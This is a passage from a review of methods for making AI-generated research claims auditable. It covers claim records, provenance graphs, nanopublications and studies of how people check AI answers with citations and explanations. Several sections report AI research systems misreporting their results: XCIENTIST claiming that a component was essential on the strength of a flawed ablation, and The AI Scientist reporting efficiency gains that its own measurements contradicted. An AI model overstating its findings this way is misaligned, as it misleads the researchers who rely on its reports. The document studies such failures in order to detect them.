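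Claim-locked reporting avoids part of this problem because it records a reason for each downgrade, such as the link between BMI and the obesity groups. But the controller also sends warnings to the language model that writes the connecting text, and Liao's results suggest that some models would be more cautious than the warnings require. Fan and colleagues measured whether cautious wording appeared in the report, but not whether readers needed all of it.

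### Limiting conclusions to what the experiments compared

Claim-locked reporting begins after the analysis is complete, when it is too late to run a missing experiment. XCIENTIST, the AI research system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, writes a "validation contract" before an experiment that specifies the baseline, the changes to test and the files that the experiment must produce. Each part of a new method gets a switch so that the system can run the method without that part. Separate AI validators inspect the output. If a comparison is missing, the system can run it or limit the conclusion to the method as a whole.

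In one project, XCIENTIST designed a memory system with four main components for AI agents. On questions about long conversations, the system raised the score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% less text per question. Matched tests with a component removed weren't available for all four, so the final claim is only that the complete system produced the improvement. In another project, on the physics of heat, the new method had the lowest error on two problems but did worse than existing methods on a third, and the conclusion includes this exception.

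The developers compared XCIENTIST's records with those of three other AI research systems. They looked for "claim drift", which they define as any unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments, a broader definition than Li's. Their headline rates of 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST combine confirmed mismatches with claims that nobody could verify from the records. The table separates the two and totals the counts across three research tasks. The last column includes mismatches that an AI model found when it searched more widely for the missing evidence.

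| System | Checks | Unverifiable | Confirmed mismatches | After wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 | 3 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 | 1 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 | 6 | 16 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 | 7 | 23 |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. XCIENTIST's main advantage was that people could check its claims. After the wider search, its rate was about 1%, compared with 8% to 19% for the others. This is encouraging, but the systems made different claims, and the developers didn't test whether the contracts caused the difference. When people rechecked 20 of the judgements with more evidence, they changed six.

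XCIENTIST also overclaimed in some of its reports. It described one component as essential on every benchmark, but the test behind that claim skipped the component's training and left its untrained output in the final result. It said another technique made training more stable, although the experiments had compared only the final error. In both cases, the experiment XCIENTIST had run didn't test the claim. Software can easily detect that a required result is missing, but deciding whether a completed experiment isolates the right cause takes judgement, much like rating the certainty of medical evidence.

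## Machine-readable records of claims and evidence

Claim-locked reporting starts from results that a program can read. Most scientific claims exist only as sentences in papers, so someone has to extract them before software can compare or check them. Since at least 2010, researchers have proposed that authors publish their claims as data. Few authors did, mainly because the records were hard to write and authors gained little from them. AI can now draft a record for a few cents, but someone still has to check it.

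### Nanopublications and their successors

A nanopublication is a single scientific statement in the form of a small, separate unit of data. Groth, Gibson and Velterop (2010), in *The anatomy of a nanopublication*, presented the model as a way to make core statements easier to find and attribute. It has three parts:

- The assertion is the claim itself.
- The provenance explains how the claim came about, for example by linking to a paper or a method.
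- The publication information gives the creator and date of the nanopublication.

All three use RDF, a web standard that breaks information into three-part statements such as "ombradine, lowers, blood pressure". Such statements have no obvious place for limits. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) uses a template that adds a context and a qualifier. The table shows one of the paper's examples beside the trial of the imaginary drug ombradine.

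| Slot | Rat cells | Ombradine |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Endothelial cell in the rat brain | Adult aged 40 to 60 with mildly high blood pressure |
| Subject | Brief oxidative stress | 10 mg of ombradine a day for twelve weeks |
| Qualifier | Generally | ? |
| Relation | Affects | Affects |
| Object | Production of the protein Pgp | Systolic pressure |

The qualifier has an exact meaning. "Generally" means that the relation holds in at least 90% of cases, or roughly

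P(the stress affects Pgp | the stress occurs in a rat brain endothelial cell) > 0.9.

This precision makes the ombradine result hard to record. A reader can't tell from an average difference of 6 mmHg what share of patients benefited, since most could have improved a little or a few could have improved a lot. "Generally" would therefore overstate what the trial found. The template also has no slot for the 6 mmHg figure.

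Bucur and colleagues invited researchers with experience of such technology to formalise claims from published papers. Eighteen authors produced 15 records. Most did not find the work very difficult, but the organisers held 24 individual support sessions, and the authors had to define 26 of the 44 terms themselves. A record with every slot filled could still make a sweeping claim. One accepted record states that, in social groups, the relative size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain) "never" affects group size, and its context slot names no species.

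In *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013), Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues had already suggested plain English sentences as an alternative, noting that even professionals who use formal languages often confuse "some" with "all". Each sentence must be atomic (one thought), independent (understandable alone), declarative and absolute. "Absolute" means that words such as "probably" go in the provenance, not in the sentence. "Ombradine lowers blood pressure" would qualify, because the sentence may include an age range but doesn't have to. Anyone who copies it without its provenance gets a bare present-tense claim of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee counted as an overgeneralisation.

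Micropublications, which Clark, Ciccarese and Goble introduced in 2014, are closer to ordinary papers than nanopublications are. They mix text with machine-readable annotations (Knowledge Pixels, *What is "nano" about nanopublications, and how do they relate to micropublications?*, 2026) and represent both a claim and the evidence and arguments behind it.

The Open Research Knowledge Graph stores the methods and findings of papers in fields, so that readers can compare studies in a table. *Open Research Knowledge Graph* (2019) reports early signs that authors were willing to describe their work this way, but leaves open whether the approach would work on a large scale. By 2023 the graph covered more than 10,000 papers and had 1,000 users, according to *An approach based on Open Research Knowledge Graph for Knowledge Acquisition* (2023). For comparison, Zhao and colleagues' audit of invented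 references covered 2.5 million papers.

Yu and Wang (2026), in *Knows*, blame the limited use of nanopublications on the effort of writing RDF. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, adds that authors had to do this work without a matching benefit. The field study fits both explanations, since even motivated specialists needed a lot of help.

### What W3C PROV records

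PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording how something came to exist. It describes entities, activities and agents. For an AI summary of the ombradine trial, the entities would be the trial report and the summary, the activity would be the summarising, and the agents would be the model and the person who ran it. A reader could find out from the record which report the model received and when it wrote the summary.

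A PROV record can link a summary to its source report, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that PROV doesn't store which evidence supports each claim, or how. The same record would therefore fit an accurate summary and one that reversed the report's result.

It also leaves open whether an attributed statement is true. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, give the example "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC", which correctly attributes a false statement. A neutral "according to" also hides whether a source proved a statement or only supposed it. Vitali and Pasqual propose extra rules to separate knowledge, belief and conjecture. In a claim record, the evidence type partly makes these distinctions.

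### Whether AI removes the cost of writing records

Knows attaches a structured file to an existing paper. The file has entries for claims, assumptions, limitations, methods and evidence, and a claim can link directly to a limitation that restricts it. Yu and Wang estimate that an author who starts from an automatic draft needs about 15 minutes to complete the file for a typical conference paper. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a file for about $0.15 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for $0.01. At the higher price, files for 2.5 million papers would cost about $375,000, although the models read only the first 15,000 characters of each paper. The project's website lists over 10,000 publications.

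The records vary greatly in quality. Four models from other companies each wrote records in a single attempt. A strong model that answered questions from those records got only 23% to 50% right, because the records contained invented values and left out claims. Opus revised its records using feedback from an automatic checker, and 88.6% of the answers based on them were correct. But Opus also wrote the questions, so it may have asked about the details it tends to record.

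Yu and Wang then damaged 15 good records on purpose. The checker caught all 15 deleted limitations, but none of the ten wrong numbers or eight inflated confidence levels. It detected the deletions only because other entries still linked to the missing limitations. If a model never records a limitation, the checker has no broken link to detect. This kind of omission is the more likely failure in practice, given how often language models drop limitations from summaries.

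*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a system of the same name, in which AI agents publish permanent records that later agents can cite but can't alter. Every assertion must have a claim and a scope, both in free text. Pratt reasons that an agent that has to fill in the scope field must at least consider the scope. Agents must also declare which parts of a record can serve as evidence, and software rejects evidence citations to anything else, such as a plan or a message.

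Pratt's worked example is an invented cancer study. Its researchers suppress the gene MYC in four lung cancer cell lines, all four stop growing, and the researchers conclude that this type of cancer broadly depends on MYC. The Symposium record cites the four results and the general conclusion as separate pieces of evidence, a distinction an ordinary citation wouldn't show, and notes that both come from one study. However, the scope field follows the researchers' conclusion and covers established cell lines of this cancer type in general, not just the four tested. Requiring the field lets readers see this generalization but doesn't prevent it. Pratt leaves testing with research groups to future work.

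AI has therefore removed much of the work of writing records, but not the work of comparing them with the papers. In *ExtracTable*, a tool for the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a language model extracts the data and a researcher validates them.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard for deep research agents in February 2026. Its basic requirement is that checking a claim should take far less effort than producing it. The checker may use only the agent's report, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which connects sources to claims through the agent's reasoning.

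The graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*). Its nodes are *V* = *S* ∪ *R* ∪ *C*:

- A source node in *S* holds an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time.
- A reasoning node in *R* holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it.
- A claim node in *C* holds a statement and its position in the report.

Each link in *E* is labelled supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. Support links have a strength from 0 to 1. A claim's provenance path consists of all the nodes with links leading to that claim. The definitions include no field for study design or scope limits, although Rasheed and colleagues say that validation should assess the reliability of sources.

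The standard has four measures. In the second measure, a citation pair is a claim and one source it cites, *v* is how strongly the source supports the claim, and τ is a threshold that each field would choose.

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path ÷ all claims
- Provenance soundness = citation pairs with *v* > τ ÷ all citation pairs
- Contradiction transparency = contradictions between sources that the system reports ÷ all contradictions between sources
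- Audit effort = the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, measured on a sample

Suppose an agent reports on ombradine using three sources. The first trial found that pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo and that sleep didn't change. A second trial in the same age group found no difference in pressure. In a survey, some patients said they slept better. The report makes four claims. The strengths in the table are invented.

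| Claim | Cited source | Strength of support | Complete path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ombradine lowers systolic pressure. | First trial | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2. Participants took 10 mg a day for twelve weeks. | First trial | 0.95 | Yes |
| 3. Ombradine improves sleep. | Survey | 0.30 | Yes |
| 4. Ombradine is safe for long-term use. | None | | No |

Three of the four claims have a complete path, so coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the three citation pairs pass, so soundness is 67%. The sources contradict each other twice, once about blood pressure and once about sleep. If the agent flags only the disagreement about sleep, transparency is 50%.

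Claim 1 passes on both coverage and soundness, even though it drops the age range and the report never mentions the trial that contradicts it. Only transparency reflects the missing trial, and it gives the disagreement about sleep the same weight. A poor search can also raise this score, because an agent that never found the second trial would have only one contradiction to report and would score 100%.

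Whether two results contradict each other can also depend on their scope limits. If the second trial had studied people over 75, both results could be right. Software that compares only the drug and the outcome would wrongly count them as a contradiction.

Soundness is close to citation precision but is measured one source at a time, so a claim that needs two sources together can fail against each of them. The paper's worked example applies the measures inconsistently. A soundness of 0.25 is described once as one valid citation pair in four and once as one claim in four with a complete path, although the example has only three claims.

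Measuring audit effort requires timing people as they check claims, so it can't be calculated from the table. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an automatic substitute. That count would penalise a claim for having more evidence, and one long, difficult source can take more work to check than five short ones. AAR is still a proposal, and its developers have not tested whether these graphs help people check claims faster or more accurately. PaperTrail's developers, by contrast, had researchers try their claim-by-claim evidence interface in an editing task.

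### Objections to provenance graphs

Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that better models will make the graphs unnecessary. They reply that even if a conclusion drawn from dozens of papers is correct, readers must still be able to see which papers support it. That is a good reason to demand precise sources, but a well-placed citation might meet the same need. The case for a graph is stronger when a claim depends on several steps of reasoning.

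Rasheed and colleagues' reply to the objection about cost is less convincing. They cite studies in which graphs made AI agents cheaper to run or better at finding information, but those graphs helped agents do tasks and weren't audit records. They also say that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for finding a missing link, but judging whether a source supports a claim takes longer because it requires reading text. Finding contradictions takes even more work because sources have to be compared with each other, and *n* sources form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty sources form 1,225 pairs, and the 1,500 papers in a typical Kosmos run form more than 1.1 million. A practical system would have to group sources by topic first and would miss some contradictions.

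Rasheed and colleagues use a case from The AI Scientist, an automated research system, to answer other critics who think ordinary logs are enough. An experiment meant to save computation raised accuracy but used 23% more operations and took 18% longer, and the system still reported improved efficiency. Independent evaluators needed hours to work out what had happened, even with the logs. A link from the efficiency claim to the operation counts and running times would have exposed the mismatch quickly.

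But the system would have had to create that link. A reasoning node is more text from the same model, and like a citation, it may be plausible but added afterwards. Rasheed and colleagues themselves say that the model's actual reasoning disappears once it has produced the text. A graph is therefore most useful for linking claims to passages, results and other things a person can inspect, while its descriptions of the model's own thinking are the least trustworthy part.

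The last objection is that continuous checking is slow. Rasheed and colleagues reply that a short delay can prevent hours of later work. This is true if the checks catch serious errors and raise few false alarms, but Rasheed and colleagues measure neither. False alarms can be frequent enough to matter, since the most sensitive reference checker that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged half of the sound references.

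### Similarity search and contradiction

Rasheed and colleagues also argue that citation errors have a mathematical cause that larger models can't fix. Many retrieval systems turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and look for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as that of the query. They measure this with cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

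A similarity score is the same whichever statement comes first, but support has a direction. "Pressure fell in every participant" supports "pressure fell in some participants", but not the reverse. A similarity score also has no separate value for contradiction. "Ombradine lowers blood pressure" and "ombradine does not lower blood pressure" share nearly all their words, so a search will probably rate them as very similar.

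This criticism of retrieval scores is sound. A high score means that a passage is about the right topic, and nobody should treat it as evidence of support. But returning both trials of ombradine can be an advantage in the search itself, because a reader needs to know about both.

The argument fails when Rasheed and colleagues extend it to the finished report. They say that similarity search averages opposing findings, but a typical system passes the retrieved passages to the writing model as separate texts. The model reads the words, including "not", and can compare passages. Models that judge support also compute with vectors, and their judgments are often correct. The judge's verdicts in *DeepResearch Bench* matched people's on more than 90% of statements. AAR itself relies on this ability, since its example uses a language model's entailment scores to measure soundness.

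Writing models still smooth over disagreements, but Singha Roy and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the models full documents and clear instructions, without using a provenance graph.

### Records that outsiders can challenge

A correct record can become misleading when someone edits the text. Suppose an editor approves the claim "In adults aged 40 to 60, ombradine lowered systolic pressure", and a colleague later shortens it to "Ombradine lowers blood pressure". The source, analysis and approval are authentic, but they apply to the earlier version. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, call this "silent epistemic promotion", because the new claim takes on a status that was established only for the original.

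The PAC-2026 protocol has six requirements for publishing one exact version of a text. They cover the evidence, the computer runs and files, the disclosure of measurements, human authorisation, the match between the record and what readers see, and later changes such as corrections. Each check ends in a pass, a specific counterexample or a specific statement of what can't be verified. Strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval. The protocol grants a permit only if every check passes, and the permit can be used only once. An edit that changes the meaning requires a new permit.

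An outsider should then be able to reconstruct the basis of a claim and dispute it without private information from the publisher. This would protect scope limits well, since the shortened ombradine claim couldn't keep its old approval. It wouldn't help if the editor had originally approved the short version. Tiltack and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching also preserves mistaken approvals, and cite a study in which a publication checker accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported.

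In tests on formal models of the protocol, all 76 deliberately unsafe configurations produced the expected failures. No independent team has yet shown that it can build a working version from the specification alone, and the protocol still needs trials in real publishing.

### Moving the cost of checking

Ma argues that such records are needed because AI has made plausible papers much easier to write without making them equally easy to check. Writing one used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged many people from producing unreliable papers. Each reviewer has to reconstruct the argument from prose, and the next careful reader has to do it again.

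Ma proposes that authors record their argument once in a "blueprint", a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that accompanies the paper. Reviewers can attach a "risk" to individual claims, and different reviewers can check different parts. A synthesis node handles premises that support a conclusion only in combination, which AAR's pairwise soundness measure can't handle. A synthesis node can also hide a weak argument in a paragraph of prose, so Ma's software warns about suspicious uses.

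As a rough estimate, a record that takes *h* hours to write and saves each careful reader *s* hours saves time overall once it has more than *h* ÷ *s* such readers. A record that takes five hours and saves each reader 15 minutes needs more than 20, and many papers probably never get that many. If AI reduces the author's work to 15 minutes, two are enough. This supports Ma's view that structured records could succeed now after failing before. But *h* must include the time to correct the AI's draft, and nobody has measured *s* for blueprints.

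AI also makes it easy to produce a convincing blueprint for a bad paper. Ma accepts this and claims only that a fabricated argument becomes easier to challenge when each link is explicit. A reviewer still has to open the evidence and check whether it supports the claim attached to it, but can do this one piece at a time.

### What machine-checked proofs settle

Blueprints take their name and basic design from a tool for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. The tool divides a long proof into a graph of smaller statements, and Lean either verifies each one or doesn't. Ma notes that research outside mathematics has no such test.

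A theorem's hypotheses are its scope limits, and Lean checks the proof against them. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes both its endpoints always has a maximum. Without the endpoints, it may not. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because there is always a larger one. Lean would therefore reject the proof if someone deleted the endpoint condition from the theorem. An ordinary record has no such check, so someone could delete the age range from the ombradine claim without causing an error.

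This protection covers only the formal statement. An informal summary of a theorem can still omit a condition, just as a medical headline can omit an age range. A person also still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

A verified proof may also leave mathematicians without the insight they wanted from the problem, because Lean can confirm that every step follows even if nobody can explain why the theorem is true.

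## How sources, passages and explanations affect people's checking

A citation or claim record helps someone catch an error only if they look at the evidence and notice that it doesn't match the claim. Researchers have tested how people judge AI answers that come with links, passages from the source or a written explanation. In two of the experiments below, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. In a third, where people could read the evidence on the same page, researchers found no such effect.

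### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. In the invented example below, a person judges 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 right answers | 62 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (underreliance) |
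| 30 wrong answers | 8 (overreliance) | 22 (appropriate reliance) |

Suppose a person checks 100 answers, 70 of which are right, and accepts 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones. This person makes 84 correct judgements. Someone who accepted 70 answers at random would, on average, accept 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and make only 58 correct judgements. Both people accept 70% of the answers, so researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

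People who distrust the system may also reject a wrong answer without checking it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates reliance from scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (comparing it with another source). All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Some newer experiments, such as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) and *The Decision to Verify* (2026), also record which web pages participants visit.

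### Links and explanations for difficult questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Across 48 tasks, participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

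Participants judged ChatGPT's answers by their explanations, sources and contradictions. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

The team then ran a preregistered experiment, fixing their analysis plan before collecting data. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows the percentage of Theta's answers that participants accepted.

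| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When answers had no links, adding an explanation multiplied the odds that people accepted a right answer by about 1.8. The effect on wrong answers was not significantly different, so explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept answers whether they were right or wrong.

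Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002), but the rise was not statistically significant on its own.

Participants given only links still did poorly, reaching the correct final answer 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This was partly because the team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta was also much less accurate than a typical chatbot.

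If Theta had been right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, participants would have reached the correct answer in 74% of cases with both links and an explanation, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with links alone. Explanations would raise overall accuracy but also lead participants to accept more of Theta's errors, so the better choice depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

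Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the questions themselves may account for part of the gap.

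Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. They rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24% when they didn't open any and 20% when there were no links. By these figures, more than two-fifths of the improvement over answers without links came from answers whose links the participant hadn't opened. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking. People who open links may differ from those who don't, so the figures can't show exactly how much opening a link helps.

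The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The audits of AI research reports found that cited pages often don't support the claim, so links may help less in ordinary use.

### The full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested people on a task closer to checking claim records. A language model had extracted five details from each of three articles about threatened animals, including the study's location, main finding and recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

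The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers planted errors by asking it for plausible wrong answers and editing these to match the originals in style. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

Each of three groups of 54 people had a different aid:

- One group had the full article and could search it.
- Another saw three paragraphs from the article. A standard search method called BM25 had picked them for the words they shared with the answer and the name of the detail.
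- The last saw an explanation by a language model and could not open the article.

The last two rows of the table are not in the paper. They follow from the average accuracy and acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers in every group were wrong.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
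| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different mistakes. In a dataset of 100 answers, people with explanations would miss about 18 errors, compared with eight for people with the full article and six for people with passages. People with passages also took more than a quarter less time than people with the full article, but they rejected more correct answers, which someone would then have to check again.

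Participants who saw explanations did not trust them any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI system that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passages group. An explanation can therefore make readers think better of the answers it accompanies, even if they don't find the explanation itself especially trustworthy.

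The test's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes explained why the answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Anyone who believed this had good reason to accept a favourable explanation. The result shows the danger of one-sided justifications, but an AI checker that was free to disagree might have helped people find errors.

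Passages may also have had an advantage, because an error is easy to spot when an answer names Alberta and none of the three paragraphs mentions it. Real errors are often closer to what the passage says. For example, a passage giving the 6 mmHg result from the imaginary ombradine trial would seem to support "ombradine lowers blood pressure", but the trial's age range might be in a paragraph the reader never sees.

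The results for more complex answers follow the same pattern. For the location and the technology used, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, accuracy was significantly higher with the full article than with explanations. It was also higher than with passages, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs may not contain everything a reader needs to confirm a list, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people then tend to reject the answer.

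The researchers excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant had hardly used the material provided. The experiment therefore compares the aids only among people who look at them, and doesn't measure how likely each aid is to make people look.

### Fact-checking with the evidence on the same page

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation and gave all 208 participants easy access to the evidence. Each participant saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page with a click.

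One group saw only the system's judgement and how certain it was. A second group also saw an explanation of the judgement, and a third saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the evidence. For a claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it, one explanation quoted a document stating that a windmill on a good site could do so "in three years or less".

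For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's judgement or do more research. The judgement was wrong for half of the claims. The table gives percentages.

| Group | Right judgements used | Wrong judgements used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8 | 35.5 | 83 |
| Explanation of the judgement | 76.1 | 39.5 | 57 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 55 |

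The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the AI's judgements. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that access made the difference. The team planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the four-point rise in the use of wrong judgements among people given explanations of the judgement.

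The rates are also hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, whose participants had to pick one of two answers. Here, someone who was unsure could choose more research without deciding that the AI was wrong. This option makes overreliance less likely, but it also means participants declined to use about a quarter of the AI's correct judgements.

The team left source names out of the documents so that familiar names would not influence participants. Participants still tried to judge the documents' reliability, and some treated statistics as a sign of credibility. A passage without its source may therefore persuade people merely because it contains numbers.

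### Citations for claims about data

Some claims rest on a calculation, so there is no passage to show. Many chatbots display the program code instead, which is of little use to someone who can't read it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents citations that show the steps of an analysis.

In one example, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between adding an item to the cart and checking out. When a reader hovers over the number, a panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile visitors from South Africa and found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The panel also shows that the percentage refers to all South African mobile visitors, not only those who added an item.

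The team ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements alone, with code and its output, or with citations. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second. The table gives average ratings.

| Statements | No explanation | Code | Citations |
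|---|---|---|---|
| All correct (first experiment) | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct (second experiment) | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong (second experiment) | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

For correct statements, citations were not significantly better than code. This may be because participants could match the numbers in a statement with the code's output, even if they couldn't follow the code. For wrong statements, citations did much better, but the comparison was unfair. The citation display marked each wrong claim in red, along with the step that conflicted with it, while participants in the code group had to find the error themselves.

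The second experiment therefore mostly tested whether people believe a warning that is always correct. A real checking system would miss some errors and flag some correct claims, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to those mistakes. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions, as Law and colleagues acknowledge. A version with the same panels but no red marks would show whether seeing the steps helps people find errors on their own.

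### How often people open sources

The lowest rate of source checking comes from ordinary web use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% for pages without a summary.

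The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries the following month, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also matter too little to be worth checking.

People check sources more often in experiments, but still not often when the evidence is on another page. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot their own questions and checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had them.

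People checked sources most often in studies that encouraged checking or made it easy. Participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study clicked on sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in their online experiment, probably because talking to a researcher made them more careful. In the fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none.

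People report checking more than the browsing records suggest. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most said they verified AI answers at least some of the time. Many did so by searching elsewhere, which a count of citation clicks would not include. Even so, a design that relies on readers to follow links will probably leave most claims unchecked.

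### Trust in citations that nobody opens

If few people open citations, the presence of citations may matter more than what they contain. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in an experiment with 4,927 American adults, who rated AI search results on topics such as gun control and vaccines. References made people trust the results more and be more willing to share them. The increase was the same even when the references were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

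Ding and colleagues found a smaller version of the same problem. They gave participants answers with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with valid links, but more than answers with no links. They could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. An address about an unrelated subject is easier to recognise as wrong than an invented reference on the right topic, which may explain why citation quality affected trust in this experiment but not in Li and Aral's.

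The two studies measured trust, not whether people accepted an answer. In Ding's study, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or what they found may have caused the doubts. In the fact-checking study, too, people who trusted the AI system less used the evidence more (r = −0.29).

Studies disagree about whether more citations increase trust further. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five. But *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of users' preferences between AI search answers, found that they favoured answers with more citations. Supporting and irrelevant citations raised preference by almost the same amount (regression coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

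The results may differ because users in *Search Arena* compared answers and could see when one had more citations, while Ding's participants always saw the same number and had nothing to compare it with. If developers train models on users' preferences, the *Search Arena* result suggests that the training would reward adding citations whether or not they support the text.

Learning whether an answer is correct can outweigh these effects. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues added indicators of the AI's sources or confidence to answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly changed how participants saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, which people outside an experiment often never find out.

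### Why explanations had different effects

The three experiments that tested written explanations differed in several ways. Percentages in the table are shares of wrong answers that people accepted or used.

| | Factual questions | Details from articles | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available with the explanation | None, or three web links | None | Two documents on the same page |
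| What the explanation did | Gave reasons for the answer | Usually justified the answer | Quoted or summarised the evidence |
| Alternative to accepting | Choose the other answer | Mark the answer as incorrect | Do more research |
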